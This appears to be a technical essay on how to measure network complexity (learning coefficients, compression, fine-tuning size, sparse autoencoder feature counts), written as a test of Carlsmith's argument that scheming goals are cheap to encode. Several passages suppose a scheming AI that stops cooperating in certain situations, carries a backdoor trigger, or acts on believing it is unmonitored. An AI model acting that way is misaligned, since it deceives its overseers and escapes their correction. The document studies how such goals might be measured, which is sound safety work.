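Researchers can also test the estimator on a network whose algorithm they have worked out. A common choice is a network trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as a clock does with hours. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a hackathon project, applied the estimator to a one-layer network trained on this task. Knowing the algorithm doesn't provide the exact λ, so this kind of test can only show whether estimates move in the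 expected direction. For example, a network that has memorised the answers must store up to p² of them, so its LLC should grow faster with p than that of a network that has learned to add.

A comment on the project also raises the question of how many of the flat directions came from dead neurons, which never or almost never activate. Dead neurons lower the LLC whatever algorithm the rest of the network uses. *Measuring Dead Directions* tried to estimate the coefficient of a single dead unit separately, but the result was negative, and no calibration of the sampler corrected it.

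### What remains unchecked in large transformers

Nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Lau and colleagues trained a small transformer with 3.4 million parameters ten times and got similar estimates in every run, all far below the number of parameters. This agreement shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that the estimates are accurate, because a systematic error would affect every run.

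There is also no proof that the sampler converges. Existing proofs assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from a solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for any linear network with more than one layer, and they consider it unlikely to hold for other degenerate models. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) suggests that, for small step sizes, SGLD drifts from less degenerate regions to more degenerate ones. A long chain might therefore measure a simpler neighbour of w* instead of w* itself.

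Researchers can't easily confirm that a transformer is at a minimum either, and they often take measurements during training, when it probably isn't at one. On a four-layer language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values without obvious warning. The largest language models in the work they review had about 100 million parameters. The trillion-parameter model in Carlsmith's estimates would be 10,000 times larger.

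### Restricting the coefficient to some weights or some data

An LLC for the whole network includes everything the network has learned. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced two ways of narrowing it:

- A weight-refined coefficient holds most of the parameters fixed and varies only a chosen set V, such as the weights of one component.
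- A data-refined coefficient uses the loss on a chosen kind of data q′, such as computer code, instead of the loss on all the training data.

One can restrict the weights to V and measure the loss on q′ at the same time. The definition is the same as before, except that the volume includes only settings of the weights in V, and the tolerance applies to the loss on q′. The sampler updates only the weights in V and computes its losses on q′.

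The coefficients of the parts don't have to add up to the coefficient of the whole. If the loss is (a − b)², varying either parameter alone gives a coefficient of 1/2, and varying both also gives 1/2, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

Wang and colleagues applied these measures to a language model with two layers of attention heads, the transformer components that bring in information from earlier words. They first sorted the heads by function. Some attend mainly to the current or previous word. Others, called induction heads, continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. The rest had mostly memorised multigrams, which are common short sequences of words or symbols.

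The heads' weight-refined coefficients were similar early in training and then diverged. When the researchers grouped the heads only by the shape of their coefficient curves over training, the groups matched the types. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients tended to follow simple rules, such as continuing a pattern or matching brackets. Because the researchers had identified the types independently, this is good evidence that the coefficient tracks something close to description length, though it comes from one small architecture.

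Two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on the full training data, but one had a much higher coefficient than the other on code alone. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these passages contained more punctuation and other structural symbols. Wang and colleagues don't guarantee that individual values are accurate, but they have reason to believe that the order of the heads is correct.

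To measure a goal, a researcher would need both restrictions. Suppose two goals differ by 50 parameters, as in Carlsmith's estimate for pointers. If each parameter contributes one half, the coefficients differ by 25. The calibrated estimate in *Measuring Dead Directions* had an uncertainty of about 2%. For a model with an LLC of one million, that would be 20,000, far more than the difference between the goals. Varying only the weights that link concepts to actions would remove most of the LLC unrelated to the goal, provided that one could find those weights.

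The CoinRun agent could reach every coin in training by running to the right, so the weights between its coin detector and its moves could change considerably without affecting the loss. A coefficient measured on the training levels would largely miss these weights. Besides restricting the weights, the researcher would need levels in which the coin is somewhere else.

But the agent does badly on such levels by the developers' standard, so w* is no longer a minimum and the estimate may be negative. The developers could replace their loss with a measure of how far the agent's choices depart from those it made with its original parameters. This measure is zero at w* and never negative. The resulting coefficient would measure how precisely the chosen weights must be set to preserve the agent's behaviour on those levels. For a schemer, the equivalent levels are the situations in which it would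 stop cooperating, and the developers would have to produce those situations before they could measure anything.

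## Measuring complexity by compression

Compression is a cruder way than the LLC to test how precisely training had to set a network's parameters. Instead of sampling nearby parameters, a researcher degrades the parameters step by step until the network's performance suffers:

1. Measure the network's average loss L on a fixed data set.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, such as 0.5.
3. Choose a compression scheme with one setting that controls how hard it compresses.
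4. Compress harder until the loss exceeds L + ε.
5. Report the last setting before that point, which is the critical level.

Researchers mostly use four schemes:

- Quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of a few levels. With levels at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, a parameter of 0.37 becomes 0.5 and one of 1.8 becomes 1. The critical level is the smallest number of levels that works, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per parameter.
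- Pruning sets parameters to zero, either one at a time or in whole units such as attention heads. The critical level is the smallest share that has to stay.
- Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of thinner ones. Keeping 100 of the 1,000 singular values of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix leaves 200,100 numbers instead of a million. Keeping more than about 500 saves nothing.
- Added noise shifts every parameter at random, and the critical level is the largest shift the network tolerates. Noise doesn't shorten the description by itself, but nobody needs to store a parameter more precisely than the error it can absorb.

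### A description length for networks

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals and colleagues connect compression to the LLC through a two-part code. Both parties know the network's architecture. The model that the sender names is a probability distribution that the network can produce, and the data are n examples. The excess length Rₙ is the number of extra bits compared with a code based on the true distribution. They prove that some two-part code achieves

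Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is the multiplicity from the volume law. To leading order, the excess is λ log n. The proof constructs the code in four steps:

1. The two parties agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution the network can produce is within ε of one on the list.
2. The name of each listed distribution has length log(Vol(W)/V(ε)). Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space, and V(ε) is the volume of the parameters that come within ε of that distribution.
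3. Because V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, the name's length grows like λ log(1/ε).
4. An error of ε adds about nε to the length of the encoded examples. The best ε is about 1/n. A finer list makes the names longer and saves almost nothing on the examples. A list that is g times coarser adds about g to the examples and saves only about λ log g on the name.

The digit classifier has an LLC of about 1,000. With 65,536 training examples, log₂ n is 16, so the leading term is about 16,000 bits. For a regular model of the same size, it would be about 15 million bits.

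The code assigns short codewords to distributions that fill a large volume of parameter space, so Belrose and Pope's objection to description length applies to it. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can produce the true distribution exactly. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language, and they partly avoid this problem by treating each block of text as one example. They add that the theory doesn't yet explain abilities gained in fine-tuning.

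### Bits per parameter

Quantization lays a grid with spacing h over all d parameters. The grid cell around the solution has a volume of about h^d, and it should fit inside the region where the loss stays within the tolerance, whose volume is about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives 1/h levels per parameter, or

bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

For two parameters and ε = 2⁻⁸, the total is 8λ bits, or 8 bits when λ = 1 and 2 bits when λ = 1/4.

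For simple losses, the number of bits needed can be checked by hand, ignoring constant factors. The loss w₁² + w₂² stays below 2⁻⁸ when both parameters are within about 2⁻⁴ of their best values, so each needs 4 bits. The loss w₁⁴ stays below 2⁻⁸ when w₁ is within 2⁻² of its best value, whatever the value of w₂, so w₁ needs 2 bits and w₂ needs none. However, ordinary quantization gives every parameter the same number of bits, including those that don't affect the loss.

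| Loss | λ | Total bits by the rule | Total bits with equal rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 | 8 |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 4 |

The rule and the rounding disagree because the rule compares only volumes. If the region is long and thin, a square cell of the same volume sticks out at the sides. For w₁², where only one of 1,000 parameters matters, the rule still gives 4 bits, while rounding all the parameters equally takes 4,000. The rule therefore gives the number of bits a well-designed code could achieve, and plain quantization may need far more.

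### The Pythia experiment

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a suite of language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints (copies saved during training) from steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they searched for the rounding range that did the least harm, then found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend at about that point, and other tolerances gave similar results.

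The number of levels rose linearly with the estimated LLC, and the linear fits accounted for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98). But the fits leave out some of the plotted checkpoints from each training run. The researchers also dropped everything after step 90,000, where training appeared unstable, and for two of the small models they dropped step 90,000 itself because quantization failed there.

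The rule predicts that the logarithm of the number of levels is linear in λ, so the number itself should grow exponentially. The plots instead show a straight line for the number itself, but over a short range a line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart. Even if the number of levels doubled along exactly the exponential curve the rule predicts, a straight line would fit with an R² of 0.99. The experiment therefore supports a close relationship between λ and the number of levels, but not this particular formula.

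The formula's absolute values are also badly wrong. When ε is 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ bits for the entire model. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds, and a few hundred bits can't store a language model with billions of parameters. One reason may be that a tolerance of 0.5 is too large for a law about very small tolerances. Another may be that equal rounding uses bits on parameters that don't matter. The LLC estimates may also be far too low. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the unsolved problems of estimation. Their sampler pulled the parameters towards the solution with a strength of 300, compared with the 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend.

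Training time could explain some of the correlation between the LLC and the number of levels, because both rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gave similar curves. Comparing networks with equal amounts of training but different LLCs would be a stronger test.

The other schemes gave weaker results:

| Scheme | Result on Pythia |
|---|---|
| Quantization with the range set by the largest parameter | The number of levels still rose with the LLC, but straight lines fitted less well |
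| Low-rank factorization | The share of parameters needed mostly rose with the LLC, but levelled off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each parameter | The tolerated noise mostly fell as the LLC rose, as expected |
| Noise of equal size for all parameters | The relation was less clear, probably because the parameters changed in size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | The curves were too uneven to compare with the LLC |

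Some of these differences come from the schemes themselves. In small language models, most parameters are in the matrices that convert words to activations and back. The factorization did not compress those matrices, so the share of parameters remaining was always close to 1. The pruning test allowed 1,000 steps of retraining, so its results also depend on how quickly a network can relearn what it lost.

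### Compressing the change made by fine-tuning

Almost all of a network's compressed size comes from its general knowledge. To isolate one learned behaviour, a researcher can compress only the difference between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. The decoder already has the pretrained model, so the compressed difference doesn't have to describe any of that model's concepts. Of the available measurements, this is the closest to the conditional complexity K(g | w), where w is the pretrained model and the added behaviour stands in for the goal g.

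Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured the change by restricting where fine-tuning can go. They write the parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pv,

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, v is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads them over all the parameters. The receiver can regenerate P from a random seed, so only v and the seed need sending. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

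For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 335 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough to learn to recognise paraphrases, and 774 were enough to learn to recognise equivalent questions. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take about 6,600 bits, or less than a kilobyte. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 numbers for the same tasks. When Aghajanyan and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of later tasks fell steadily during pretraining, although the model hadn't seen those tasks. Better pretrained weights therefore let a new behaviour be described with fewer numbers.

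The 90% criterion is lenient. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing already scores 50%, so the target requires only about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. Random projections also give only a loose upper bound on the dimension, and Aghajanyan and colleagues expect the true dimension to be much lower.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns which directions to change. It adds a trained product AB of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W. On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, LoRA trains about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer. They kept the strongest directions of each pretrained matrix, combined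 them using fixed random matrices, and trained only a few coefficients shared across the network.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91% by training only 13 coefficients, or 26 bytes. With 120 coefficients, it reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 coefficients and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They suggest this is because a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it relevant, while a written solution contains many incidental details that the model is also trained to reproduce.

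Much of the 15-point gain may depend on how the researchers ran the test. In a second set of results in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and 13 coefficients raised this to 91.8%. Averaged over six mathematics tests, 13 coefficients gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Even so, the gap between the two training methods shows that the size of an update depends on the training method as well as the behaviour, so a comparison of two goals would have to use the same method for both.

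### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these methods on one scale. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ.

This measure counts everything needed to make the model perform the task, unlike a probe's description length. The programs are Python scripts, and standard software libraries don't count towards their length. A script can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples with instructions to fine-tune on them, or the weights of an adapter such as LoRA. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest.

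With a program of 4,358 bits, Olmo3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.2% on GSM8K. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without such a program. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many. A complexity figure for a behaviour is therefore of little use unless it comes with the performance level, δ, and the ranking of two behaviours by complexity could reverse as δ rises.

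Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the same scale to criticise an earlier result. In 2024, Liu and colleagues compressed a fine-tuning update to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is still 3 billion bits. The whole GSM8K fine-tuning data set compresses to about 30 million bits, so sending the data and repeating the training takes a hundredth of the length. Relying on the one-bit method alone would therefore overestimate the complexity at least a hundredfold. All these lengths are only upper bounds, so they can't reliably rank two behaviours by complexity.

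The choice of w also matters. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After the developers trained it further, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. This may be partly because the further training included GSM8K's training problems. Any behaviour a model has already acquired will appear to need almost no bits, so a fair comparison of two goals has to start from a checkpoint that has acquired neither.

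The method has poor resolution for Carlsmith's estimate. A difference of 50 bits between two pointers is about 1% of the length of the shortest useful program for GSM8K. If both goals used the same script, its length would cancel, but the result would still be a difference between two upper bounds. The program also has to produce behaviour that reaches a given score, and behaviour doesn't determine a goal. The method is better suited to behaviour that can be scored directly, such as the response to a backdoor's trigger.

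### Compressing a mechanism

Updates show what fine-tuning adds but not how the network carries out a behaviour. Parameter decomposition instead splits a trained network into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for a set of components, each a vector as long as the network's full list of parameters, with the following properties:

- The components add up to the original parameters.
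- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is simple, which means that it involves few layers and has low rank in each of them.

Together, these conditions are meant to give a short description of the mechanisms the network uses on each input. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy networks, but each component takes as much memory as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the memory needed by using rank-one pieces of single matrices as components. They trained a second network to predict which pieces an input needs, then checked the predictions by shrinking the other pieces by random amounts. Their tests were also on toy networks.

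Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Each piece consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so one position uses roughly 1–3% as many numbers as the network has outside its word embeddings (about 28 million). This saving applies only to individual inputs, since all 9,972 pieces together contain at least 15 million numbers.

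The pieces reproduce the network well on average but not in the worst case. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the decomposed versions had losses between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how Bushnaq and colleagues removed the supposedly unneeded pieces. They also searched for the most harmful way to remove these pieces. After 20 steps of search, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps by 25. The researchers don't think complete resistance to such a search is desirable, but the result means 205 may undercount the pieces that matter.

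An alternative is to train networks whose mechanisms are easy to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each deleted unit's activation with its average value.

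One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons detected the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string. The circuit for deciding whether a list is nested had 7 nodes and 4 connections. In a model with a million nonzero weights, listing 9 connections would take at most about 180 bits, plus the bits needed to state their strengths. The 180 bits are close to the scale of Carlsmith's estimate for a pointer, although these tasks are far simpler than any goal that matters for scheming.

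Circuit size also depends on the network, not just the task. In ordinary networks, circuits for the same tasks were about 16 times larger than in weight-sparse networks with the same overall loss. An ordinary network may spread a simple computation over many weights, all of which then count towards the size of the pruned circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that one weight can take part in many circuits, so the sizes of separate circuits can't be added up. A behaviour that reuses existing weights adds less to the network's complexity than the size of its circuit. Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse networks will ever match the most capable models, so for now the method can't be applied directly to the models that the argument about scheming concerns.

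### Behaviour that the average loss hardly registers

Every scheme described here preserves only what the chosen loss measures on the chosen data. Suppose a cue occurs in one example in a million, and compression destroys the model's response to it, adding 10 to the loss on each such example. The average loss rises by 0.00001, far below the tolerance of 0.5 from the Pythia experiment, which would allow the same increase on up to 5% of all examples. The critical level would then describe a network that no longer has the behaviour the researcher wanted to measure.

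Lowering the tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because small rounding errors on ordinary text would exceed a tolerance of 0.00001 long before the rare behaviour failed. The researcher has to set a separate tolerance for examples that contain the cue, which requires knowing the cue. Without such examples, a pruned circuit may also omit whatever the network would do in unfamiliar cases.

The critical level can also overstate how many bits an ability needs. Urdshals and colleagues note that much of a language model's capacity goes to memorised text, which may have nothing to do with that ability. If the tolerance is set on the general training loss, the compressed network has to keep the memorised text, and the bits that store it count toward the critical level.

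## Counting features in a sparse dictionary

Quantization and pruning give a single measurement for everything the chosen loss depends on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides a network's activations into entries called latents, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A researcher can then count how many latents one concept uses, but the count depends heavily on the choice of SAE.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

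An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. For each activation vector x, the encoder gives every latent a value, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those values:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. A latent fires on an input when its value zᵢ is above zero. Training minimises

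‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which has strength λ and keeps most latents at zero on any one input. Training also fixes the length of every direction at 1, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller. A common alternative, the Top-K SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the K largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.

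### Three counts for one concept

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 100 of them from base64 strings, and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, three of which matter here.

| Latent | Base64 tokens it fires on (of 100) | Other tokens it fires on (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 96 | 10, all in web addresses |
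| Capital letters | 60 | 200 |
| Web addresses | 0 | 30, including those 10 |

The simplest score is the number of latents that fire for the concept, which requires a threshold. If a latent has to fire on at least 10% of the base64 tokens, the count is 2. If at least half of the tokens it fires on must also be base64, the capital-letter latent drops out and the count is 1. A requirement like the second is necessary because some latents fire on almost anything. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a latent that fired on 20% of all tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Most of the rarer, interpretable latents fired only when it did.

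A k-sparse probe is a linear probe restricted to k latents. The score is the smallest k that reaches a set accuracy. The base64 latent alone makes 14 errors in 1,000, so k is 1 for a target of 98%. For a target of 99%, k is 2, because adding the web-address latent with a negative weight cuts the errors to 4. The first count leaves out that latent because it never fires on base64. An exact search would have to try all 523,776 pairs of latents. Ranking latents by how well each one does alone is quicker, but it can overestimate k because it can miss latents like the web-address one, which is useless alone.

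The last score is a number of bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the dictionary as a code. For each input, the sender names the latents that fire and gives their values, which takes at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D) bits.

L₀ is the average number of latents that fire, B is the number of bits per value, and D is the size of the dictionary. With 7-bit values and 1,024 latents, each latent that fires takes 17 bits. An average of 1.56 of the three latents fire on a base64 token, so the concept takes 26.5 bits.

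Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that a published GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, about 65 of which fire on each token, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly favours the dictionary because the dictionary reconstructs only 93% of the variance. They also consider a dictionary with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and say it would need 13,993 bits. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, so they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. Their conclusion still holds because 2,006 is more than 1,405.

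These totals measure how many bits it takes to report a concept to someone who already has the dictionary. They exclude the dictionary itself, which the sender transmits once. log₂ D is the length of an address in Carlsmith's database picture, and it is 14.6 bits for the GPT-2 dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) discusses an example in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, while a larger one had separate latents for letters, digits and ASCII (plain-text) characters in base64. Suppose that in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, these three fire on 60, 25 and 15 of the 100 base64 tokens, never together and never on other text. Suppose also that the capital-letter latent no longer fires on base64.

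| Score for base64 | 1,024 latents | 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that fire on at least 10% of base64 tokens | 2 | 3 |
| Smallest k for 98% accuracy | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest k for 99% accuracy | 2 | 3 |
| Bits per base64 token | 26.5 | 21 |

Both columns describe the same network. In the larger dictionary, base64 looks more complex by the two counts and simpler by the number of bits.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover, and a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words that start with S may stay at zero on "short" because another latent already represents that word. If 20 common S words each have their own latent, a probe for words starting with S needs 21 latents, those 20 and the general one, to classify them all correctly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and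 colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that an inactive latent does not show that the information is missing.

The sparsity penalty encourages both effects. Suppose a network represents a labrador by adding a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction, which are perpendicular and have length 1. If one latent fires for each direction, each with a value of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent that points along the sum gives an equally good reconstruction with a value of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. A dictionary with room for only two latents can therefore lower its loss through absorption, with one latent for labradors and the other for all other dogs. A larger dictionary can lower its loss through splitting, with a latent for every breed and none for dogs in general.

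Dorrell proves a more general result for an idealised dictionary with this penalty. At an optimum, no latent can fire only when another does, unless the two have the same direction. He checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary and found no exceptions on the kind of text used to train the dictionary, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. One latent that responded to French loan words in English text fired throughout French text. A feature count on unfamiliar text can therefore be wrong even if the dictionary worked well on its training data.

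Top-K SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but merging two latents still frees one of the K places for active latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained Top-K dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. As the dictionaries grew, the latent for words starting with "a" at first matched its concept less well, then recovered in the largest ones. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per input as the largest, so the tight limit on active latents, rather than dictionary size, probably caused the splitting in this case. But a looser limit isn't always better. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test with 128 known features in which a Top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 and only 23.4% with K = 50.

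### Do dictionaries contain basic units?

Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder weights led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. (Identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

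Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it would fire. Its partner in the other dictionary fired on fragments of longer words, and their similarity was about 0.10. A researcher counting latents for legal citations could get different answers from the two runs. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a higher K reduced it. SAEs with the sparsity penalty overlapped more than Top-K ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries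 of this kind had found over 90% overlap on GPT-2.

These percentages measure how much two dictionaries' latents overlap, not how many latents a concept takes up. Two dictionaries could split base64 differently and still use three latents each. Only repeating the count with other seeds would show how stable that number is.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether latents are basic units. They trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first and found that latents from a large dictionary were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. Dictionary size can therefore change which of two concepts counts as simpler, because a larger dictionary can reduce the number of latents needed for a specific concept while increasing it for a general one. For example, base64 takes one latent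 in the small dictionary and three in the large one, while "digits in base64" might take two in the small dictionary (one for base64 and one for digits) and takes one in the large one.

Latents from a smaller dictionary can also be broken down into latents from a larger one. Peng and colleagues found a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents that fired on both mathematical transformations and the Transformers films, and they could write it as a combination of latents from their largest dictionary. If each dictionary's latents are combinations of the other's, neither breakdown shows which latents are basic.

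A good fit to the activations doesn't show which concepts produced them either. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which a network has two possible activations, u and v, each occurring half the time. In one explanation, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. In another, concept a occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of cases and v otherwise, while concept b occurs the rest of the time and always produces v. Under both explanations, u and v occur equally often. But when the activation is v, d is certainly present under the first explanation, while a and b are equally likely under the second. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how concepts produce activations.

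Peng and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of a few directions from one fixed list of "atomic" features. They prove that, under suitable conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of this list, starting with the most common features. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, the baseline.

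These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the studies measured different things. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions, looked for matches in larger dictionaries, and used vectors for whole texts instead of activations at single tokens. Their results are good evidence that part of a dictionary is stable. Common features were more likely to persist, so this stability is little help in counting latents for a rare concept, such as a model's belief that no one is monitoring it.

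### Concepts that fill a curve or a region

An SAE represents each concept as a direction, but some concepts may need more than one dimension. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two firing at once. Adding more latents lowers the sparsity penalty without improving the reconstruction.

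| Latents evenly spaced around the circle | Average penalty for exact reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27λ |
| 8 | 1.05λ |
| 16 | 1.01λ |
| No limit | 1.00λ |

Dorrell proves that this continues as long as there are new directions to cover. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary has one for every direction in which data lie, measured from a central point, and leaves out only data within a distance λ of that point. When the data formed a cross with four arms, a dictionary of 30 latents used only four. A circle has infinitely many directions, so the count can rise until every data point has its own latent. If only one latent may fire at a time, the count depends instead on how much error is allowed. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and below 1% takes 315.

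A similar problem arises when a concept fills a region. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of points in activation space. In an SAE with the ReLU encoder above, each latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, and a group of latents picks out the points where all of them fire. For a smooth convex region in r dimensions, the paper's bound on the error of the best group of m latents shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/(r − 1)). Dividing the bound by 100 requires 10 times as many latents in two dimensions, 100 times as many in three and 10,000 times as many in five.

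If the concept surrounds other points, as a ring surrounds a disc, no number of latents can separate it in this way. A k-sparse probe may need fewer latents because it can weigh them against each other and doesn't need all of them to fire. Lamsiyah and colleagues review some newer methods that look for subspaces or curved surfaces directly. A researcher using one of these could report the circle as a single two-dimensional feature.

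### Repairs and what they fix

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, order their latents and train nested groups of them to reconstruct the activations. For example, the first 1,000 latents might reconstruct the activations alone, then the first 4,000, and then all of them. The loss is the sum of the groups' errors. Suppose the dog latent is in the first group and the labrador latent is added in the second. If the dog latent stays at zero on a labrador, the first group's squared error is 2. If it fires with a value of 1, the error is 1. The second group can reconstruct the rest in either case, so absorption now raises the loss.

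Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE goes further by assigning latents to parents during training and letting a latent fire only when its parent does. They compared both designs with a Top-K SAE on GPT-2, using 24,000 latents, of which 32 to 80 fired on an average input. Both did better than Top-K on standard tests of splitting and absorption, and had fewer latents for arbitrary combinations, such as "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". Tree SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the other design, but many of its latents never fired, and some parents were unrelated to their children. A third hierarchical design, based on matching pursuit, had the lowest reconstruction error but did worse than Top-K on splitting and absorption, so a low reconstruction error doesn't make a dictionary suitable for counting.

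With a tree, a researcher can also count a parent once and leave out its subdivisions, so splitting below the parent doesn't change the count. But the researcher still has to choose which level to count, and less splitting doesn't by itself mean that dictionaries trained with different seeds will contain the same latents.

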